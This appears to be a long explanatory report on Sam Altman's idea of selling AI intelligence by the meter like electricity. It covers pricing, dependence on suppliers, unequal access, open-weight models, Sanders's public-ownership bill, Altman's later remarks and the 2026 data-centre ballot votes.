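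The strongest models already come with conditions, although Altman had said people would use metered intelligence "for whatever they want to use it for". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, and researchers must apply for fuller access. OpenAI also restricts its specialised models for security and life sciences to approved customers. The companies have a good reason, since the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon, but private companies are still choosing who may use the best tools for certain kinds of thinking.

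Customers saw the risk of depending on an AI provider in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 became unavailable soon after its release. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. Until they returned on 1 July, anyone who had built their work around Fable 5 had to use something else because of a dispute in which they had no say.

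The best reply to this objection is that most customers could switch suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell strong models, and a business can write its software to make switching between them easy. But three or four suppliers are not many, and competing with them is very expensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

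Switching may also become harder. At the summit, Altman described AI tools that would soon have "close to full context of our company", including its documents, messages, code and customer data. He said he already took new business ideas to OpenAI's tools before discussing them with another person. Changing suppliers would be far more trouble for a company whose AI system had that much information about it than changing electricity companies is for a household. In the same interview, Altman said he expected integration into customers' work to be one thing that set AI companies apart.

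#### Unequal access

Tom's Guide also asked whether better AI for those who could afford it would widen the gap between rich and poor. Anthropic's plans are a clear example of model access that depends on price. Its plan comparison lists smaller models for free users, adds Claude Opus for Pro subscribers, and also gives Max subscribers some use of Fable.

How much this matters depends on the work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects. Someone who earns a living from such projects could gain a lot from the more expensive plan. But Opus scored slightly higher than Fable on one measure of office work, and Anthropic recommends it for most everyday tasks, so many people would lose little by choosing the cheaper plan.

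Customers who pay more also get served sooner. Max subscribers get priority when the service is busy, and among OpenAI's Pro plans, only the $500 one includes the company's fastest mode. Altman told the summit that large Indian companies had asked him how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it. If compute runs short, customers like these will be the last affected.

#### Does abundance solve the problem?

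Altman's answer to unequal access was to build so much compute that nobody would have to go without. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Demand can grow faster than that. Epoch AI also found that the value of coding-agent use among OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't continue for long, and researchers who don't pay their own bills aren't typical customers, but it shows how much more AI people may want when someone else is paying. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so supply can't respond quickly to a jump in demand.

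If supply does catch up, as Altman predicts, poorer customers will be able to afford more and better AI. Free unlimited chat is a step in this direction. Abundance would do much less to reduce AI companies' control over their customers. A company that sells plenty of cheap AI can still change its terms, as GitHub and Anthropic did this year, and such a decision matters more as more people use its product. Customers would be safer with good alternatives and some legal right to notice, appeal or continued service. Altman offered none of these in his speech about flooding the market.

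### A comparison that works against Altman

Some Reddit users accepted the comparison with electricity because they thought it had implications Altman wouldn't like. Robo Rhythms quoted one who wrote, "Electricity got commoditized. No single company owns it." Another thought Altman really wanted "to be the oil company, not the electric company".

If AI becomes like electricity, the argument goes, governments will regulate it and limit what the companies can earn. If that doesn't happen, competitors will sell much the same thing and bring the price down. People will also be able to download open-weight models and avoid the meter. OpenAI can't be both an essential utility and an extremely profitable technology company in any of these cases.

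#### Regulation and modest profits

American regulators usually let electric utilities earn 9% to 10% a year on their shareholders' money. To earn 10% on the $852 billion at which investors valued it in 2026, OpenAI would need an annual profit of about $85 billion, more than four times its annualized revenue in late 2025. Investors who paid that price were clearly hoping for better returns than a utility's.

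But a company can sell AI on a meter without being regulated like a utility. No American regulator sets the price of a token, and the usual reason for controlling a utility's prices is much weaker for AI because customers can change suppliers. The Reddit user's comparison to an oil company fits better in this respect, since an oil company sells something nearly everyone needs at a market price and has no duty to serve anyone.

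The prediction about competition has more evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices as Claude Fable 5.2, and the models they replaced also matched each other on price. This may mean that each company is afraid to charge more than the other, though companies with few rivals sometimes follow each other's prices without competing very hard. Both companies did cut their prices. AI of the quality people paid a lot for a few years ago has fallen in price so steeply that it is now almost a commodity, but the companies can still charge a premium for their newest models.

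#### Open-weight models and the cost of running one

How long that premium lasts depends partly on open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier. The gap may be different for other skills, but the result suggests that a company can't charge a high price for the same ability for very long.

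Models small enough to run on a home computer are further behind. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A model that far behind may still be plenty for someone who wants help with letters or homework.

Robo Rhythms wrote that people who run such models on their own hardware do so at "zero per-query cost". That figure leaves out the electricity and, more importantly, the computer. If a suitable machine costs $3,000 and lasts three years, it costs about $83 a month. If it draws 500 watts and runs for 40 hours a month, it uses 20 kilowatt-hours, which cost $3.60 at 18 cents each. The total is about $87 a month.

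Someone who only chats would pay $87 to avoid a 24-cent bill on GPT-6 Luna. The heavy agent user from the earlier example might save money, since that work would cost $140 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $560 on Astra, but only if the home model did the jobs well enough. If a small model were sufficient, Luna would do 200 of them for $9. A person who already owns a powerful gaming computer has a much better case for running a model at home, because the extra cost is little more than electricity.

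When people run a model at home, nobody else sees their conversations, and no company can withdraw the model or change its terms. These advantages are a good answer to the worry about dependence, even for people who save no money.

The largest open-weight models, which come closest to the best closed ones, need several expensive data-centre chips, so most people who use them rent access from hosting companies, which generally charge by the token. Customers who leave OpenAI for one of these models can choose among many companies selling access to it, which keeps the price low, but they usually still pay for intelligence on a meter.

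## The clip's return in May 2026 and what Altman has said since

The meter remark spread on X again on 25 May 2026, 75 days after the summit. The new post quoted Altman in capital letters and, like the March caption, cut the quote off at "meter". Some sites that covered the post presented the remark as new.

### An old remark taken for news

Tom's Guide embedded the post in an article that referred to a "recent appearance" by Altman without dating it. Three days after the post, the Tunisian site Noqta published *Altman Pitches AI as a Metered Utility Like Electricity at BlackRock Summit* (2026), which reported that he had spoken "this week" and put the summit on 25 May. Noqta named Tom's Guide as its source, so it probably took the date from the embedded post, which shows when the video was posted rather than when it was recorded.

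BlackRock's own page about the summit gives the date as 11 March, and Gizmodo had quoted the remark the following afternoon.

The mistake made an old remark look like part of a public argument with the Vatican. On 25 May the Vatican released Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, which dealt with AI and human dignity. Noqta called the encyclical a "counterpunch" and said the two messages were in direct tension. The ideas may well conflict, but Altman spoke more than two months before the encyclical came out. Interest in the encyclical could have helped the clip spread that day, though there is no evidence that it did.

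Noqta also wrote that Altman wanted to make metering "visible and pervasive". But in March he had hoped for AI so cheap that people would stop thinking about it.

By June, at least one outlet had corrected the date. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* placed the speech in March and quoted the whole sentence. But it added that people would buy intelligence by the unit "rather than through subscriptions", which Altman had not said.

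#### Who controls the supply

Many of the March critics had objected to the price or to Altman himself. In May, more of the criticism was about who would run the system. Tom's Guide thought people had reacted partly to what the remark suggested about who might eventually control AI. It found users on X who saw a plan for centralised power over thinking.

Noqta wrote that if a handful of companies run the meters, they also decide which kinds of reasoning to sell, which to limit and which to block without telling anyone.

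Noqta also raised a problem the American coverage had missed. A Tunisian company that buys AI by the token pays a foreign supplier in dollars. If the dinar loses 10% of its value against the dollar, the company's AI bill rises by about 11% in dinars, even if OpenAI's prices and the company's use stay the same. Governments and startups in the region already have this problem with rented cloud computing.

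Noqta proposed using open-weight models and doing some of the computing domestically. That would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but help less with the currency problem, because a country that doesn't make AI chips has to import them.

The May coverage also took the comparison with utilities more literally. Tom's Guide noted that AI itself needs large amounts of electricity, water and land, and that the activist Erin Brockovich had launched a public map of data centres. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, reported that Brockovich had gathered nearly 4,000 complaints from almost every state about noise, water use and utility bills. The complaints show how widespread the conflicts are, but they don't measure what share of neighbours object.

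On Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, someone started a thread about the Tom's Guide article titled *Sam Altman says OpenAI wants to sell intelligence like a utility*. One user replied that "it could go bust first", apparently meaning OpenAI, and that Altman was talking so much because he needed the attention. OpenAI's losses make the first point a reasonable worry, but the second relies on the mistaken date, since the clip was old and someone else had reposted it.

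### Sanders's plan for public ownership

On 1 June, a week after the clip returned, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the leading AI companies. Gioino named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as targets of the bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Each company would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its stock, in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and fill half the seats on each board.

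If OpenAI issued enough new shares to give the fund half the company, every existing stake would halve, and the OpenAI Foundation's would fall from the 26% it held in October 2025 to 13%. The Foundation would also lose its right to choose all the directors.

Sanders justified the plan with an argument critics of the clip had made in March, when they accused AI companies of taking people's knowledge and selling it back to them. In a *New York Times* op-ed that Gioino quoted, he wrote that AI "is built on our collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. He said the companies had "essentially" stolen this work and that it was time to reclaim it.

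A shared fund avoids the difficulty of paying millions of writers individually, because everyone benefits whether or not they have ever written anything.

#### What would the public get?

According to NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders's office calculated that the fund could send every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion a year. Half of OpenAI, at its $852 billion valuation, is worth $426 billion. OpenAI loses money, so it has no profits to share. The fund would have to sell shares to pay people, and it would give up votes with each sale.

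A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need $6.8 trillion to keep up the payments. Norway's oil fund is worth a little more than $2 trillion. The cheques therefore depend on including much larger companies or on AI companies growing enormously.

Sanders told NPR that the board seats mattered more than the money. If the companies' owners wanted to do something harmful, he said, the public's representatives could tell them, "sorry, you can't do that". His response addresses the worry about control more directly than anything Altman said in March.

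A public fund would not end metered pricing, though. City-owned utilities also charge by use. The fund would also give Americans conflicting interests in the price of a token, which they would pay as customers and profit from as shareholders. Gioino reported a related objection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group: a government that owns much of an industry has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Cato also noted that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors.

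There is no sign that the clip led to Sanders's proposal. He didn't mention the meter remark to NPR, and the passages of his op-ed that Gioino quoted don't refer to it. Gioino compared AI with electricity at length, but traced the comparison to a 2017 talk at Stanford by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Sanders had also been campaigning on AI for months, including with an earlier bill to pause data-centre construction.

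#### The meeting with Altman

Altman asked to see Sanders, and the two met for nearly an hour in the senator's office during the first week of June. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) described the conversation for the Associated Press in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*. According to people who knew what was discussed, Altman said he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies. He could not support a 50% stake but offered to work with Sanders on the general idea.

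Afterwards Altman called the conversation "great". Sanders's spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points, which included giving the public a large enough stake to have real decision-making power. Sanders told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic". These accounts are compatible if Altman wanted the public to share in the profits but didn't want it to control the company.

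Altman was interested in public ownership before the meter remark. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, cited a report by the news site NOTUS that he had first suggested government stakes in AI companies to President Trump in early 2025. OpenAI included public wealth funds among the proposals in a 13-page policy paper on 6 April 2026, less than a month after the summit. Altman compared them to the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic reforms in the 1930s.

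None of the coverage links the April paper to the backlash. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) covered the paper under a photograph of Altman at the BlackRock summit but didn't mention the meter.

Some of the experts Goldman quoted thought it was useful for OpenAI to put such ideas in writing. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes on this scale need hard political effort and that OpenAI had not explained how they would happen. The meeting with Sanders gave this criticism some support, since Altman endorsed the principle again but made no commitment.

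#### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who in 2025 had ruled out a bailout for AI companies, had left his White House post by then. On 5 June he wrote on X that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives. He blamed them for frightening the public with predictions of huge job losses, then withdrawing them after the damage was done.

But he opposed the plan itself. He argued that state ownership would speed up a merger of corporate and government power that had already begun. A government that controlled AI could enforce political conformity, watch Americans on a large scale and reward approved behaviour. Sacks called the likely consequences "Orwellian", a word one X user had also used for the meter remark in March.

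Sacks and Sanders agree that whoever controls AI will have a lot of power over other people. Sanders is more afraid of billionaires holding that power, and Sacks is more afraid of the state holding it. A fund without voting rights would avoid most of the danger Sacks described, but it would lack the power that Sanders considered most important. The Trump administration seemed closer to that version. According to Ma, its talks with AI companies were about shares the companies might hand over voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to households as dividends.

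Sacks didn't mention the meter remark in the parts of his post that Ma quoted, and Altman didn't mention it in his reported comments on the meeting.

### Altman's later statements

Altman kept comparing AI to a utility, but customers' bills were a growing problem for him. At an event on business use of AI in early June, he said costs had become "a huge issue". Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* reported that OpenAI's clients had not raised this before. Altman quoted a typical complaint: "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1."

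He presented this as an efficiency problem and said OpenAI would help people get more for less money. At the same event, he said the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), and that someone outside the company used even more. At November prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 billion tokens would cost $40,000 if they were all cached text and $800,000 if all new input. The unpaid intelligence bill that Gizmodo imagined in March was becoming a real worry, though mainly for companies.

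#### The Stanford interview

Altman returned to the idea of intelligence as a utility in an interview at Stanford, which Chinese media reported in June. 李's summary in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业* relied partly on AI translation, so it is a better guide to Altman's ideas than to his exact words.

Altman said early electricity companies sold light at night rather than electricity itself, because most people didn't know what electricity was or why they would need it. He thought AI still lacked an equally obvious use that would show ordinary people its value. He imagined something like an OpenAI subscription that connected all of a person's devices and ran agents in the background, which was still a utility but sounded more like a phone plan than metered electricity.

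He was also less hopeful about shortages. At the BlackRock summit he had wanted companies to "flood the market". At Stanford he said demand for intelligence had almost no natural limit, and that compute would in some sense stay scarce as long as AI kept improving. If both statements are right, building more will ease the pressure on prices but not remove it, and the risk of unequal access he warned about in March could last.

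The two positions are easier to reconcile if the shortage is mainly of the newest and most expensive AI. People might always want more of it while last year's models became nearly free. Token prices have roughly followed this pattern so far, but it would leave poorer customers permanently behind.

#### August and September

In August, Altman discussed AI's unpopularity on a podcast hosted by David Senra. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) reported that he thought the industry had explained AI's benefits poorly. He also said some public scepticism about rapid change was probably healthy.

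Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quoted more of his explanation. He complained that people building AI had talked of "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" while racing ahead, or had predicted that half of all jobs would soon disappear. He said this made the technology seem "really scary". He was blunter when he admitted to *Time* that people hate data centres, which *Fortune* reported the same month.

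Altman is probably right that such predictions frightened people. But better explanations would not have satisfied many critics of the clip. They understood that AI could be useful, but objected to who would sell it, what it would cost and whose work had gone into it.

In early September, Altman spoke with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'* excerpted CNBC's report of the conversation. He said that for a country to reject AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as rejecting electricity a century ago.

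Here he compared AI to electricity to argue that countries need it, whereas in March he had used the comparison to describe how people would pay for it. The later comparison strengthens the case for regulating AI companies like utilities, since people have a better claim to a fair price and a right to service when they can't do without a product.

American electrification is an awkward example for a private company to cite. As Gioino recounted, private utilities had largely neglected rural America, where only about 10% of people had electricity in the 1930s. The federal government stepped in through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned power company, and the private companies fought it in court.

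Several Slashdot users made the connection to public ownership themselves. One wrote that if AI is not negotiable, "then the people should own it", and another suggested customer-owned cooperatives. A third wanted to use only AI that ran on their own hardware, without a subscription. Many of the other comments were jokes or insults, and some users defended AI as a useful tool for programmers.

Altman described cheap AI more attractively in an interview with Axios (2026) in Chapel Hill. He said he had once found people with ideas but no technical skill ridiculous, but that they could now build things themselves. He had similarly said at Stanford that a founder could buy the output of 100 excellent engineers for an affordable number of tokens. Both examples depend on the price staying low.

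#### "Token pricing is fake"

On 29 October Altman appeared on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) ends with a section titled "Token pricing is fake". *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese summary of the episode, reported that Altman strongly disliked billing by the token.

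According to Huxiu, OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task for its next generation of models, instead of charging by the token. Customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if a wordy model made the work more expensive, because they didn't want OpenAI to set prices in a way they couldn't check.

Each method carries a risk for the customer. Suppose a job should take 30,000 output tokens, which cost $1.20 on Astra. If the model produces 60,000 instead, the customer pays OpenAI twice as much, $2.40, for the same result. With a fixed price of $2 per job, OpenAI would bear the cost of the extra tokens, so it would have a good reason to make the model concise. But if OpenAI later cut its own cost to 20 cents per job, it could keep charging $2, and the customer might never find out.

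A token price is at least public, and customers can compare it with what competitors charge. For that reason, some of OpenAI's biggest customers defended metered pricing against Altman, who had made it notorious. But these were businesses with software to track their spending, so their preference is weak evidence of what a household would want.

A price per task is still metered pricing, but with a larger unit. A laundrette charges per wash instead of for the water and electricity, and someone with twice as much laundry still pays about twice as much. Altman's dislike of tokens therefore didn't mean he had given up on charging by use.

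The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had also let some large customers choose to pay only when the AI completed a task, such as dealing with a customer support request. If a shop sent 1,000 requests and the AI resolved 700 at $1 each, the shop would pay $700, and OpenAI would bear the cost of the 300 failures. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as resolved, since a customer who gives up and closes the chat can look much like one who got an answer.

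#### Money and control

Elsewhere in the same podcast, Altman came closer to addressing the March objections. According to Huxiu, he said that if one company can spend $10,000 on compute and its rival can spend $100,000, the result of their competition is obvious. He said that how society should think about dividing up compute is a big question, but Huxiu's summary doesn't include an answer.

He also had a real example of the very expensive problems he had described at the summit. OpenAI had spent about $10 million on compute for a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and several hundred million dollars on mathematics in total. He bet that within a year the company could produce the same proof for a hundredth of the cost, or about $100,000.

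The price of a given result can fall very quickly while inequality grows. Altman said that a few years ago it was hard to get much more help with a problem by spending over a dollar on it. Now a customer can put thousands of agents to work on one problem, so rich customers can get far more by spending more. He acknowledged that the gap between ordinary users and the most advanced ones was widening.

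On control, Altman said the industry had failed to explain why the benefits of AI were worth the risks, and that people feared a future with no job and no say. He rejected a world where most people live on a basic income while a small group in San Francisco decides everyone's future, and said the answer was to put the technology into people's hands. That may give people more power in their own lives, but it would not give them any say over OpenAI's prices or rules, which was what Sanders had asked for.

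None of the reports of these appearances quotes Altman on the clip or the reaction to it. He talked repeatedly about AI's unpopularity and the cost of tokens, but he does not seem to have responded directly to the March backlash.

### Polls and the November votes

The public remained wary of AI, and in October the polling organisation AP-NORC published a survey headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Altman had told reporters in June that people could use AI a lot, like it and still be anxious about the future. ChatGPT's growth during the year suggests that many people felt this way.

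Opposition to data centres had more practical effects. On 1 June, Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, appeared with Altman at a large data centre site under construction in the state. Representative Rashida Tlaib, also a Democrat, called the project "disgusting". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the Associated Press that construction should stop until the companies agreed to pay for their own power and water.

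On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cited CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already worried about a project, so these places were not a random sample of the country. The voters were deciding about buildings, water and electricity bills, not about how OpenAI charges for tokens. But Altman's plan for keeping AI cheap depends on building many more data centres, and the votes will make some of them harder to build.
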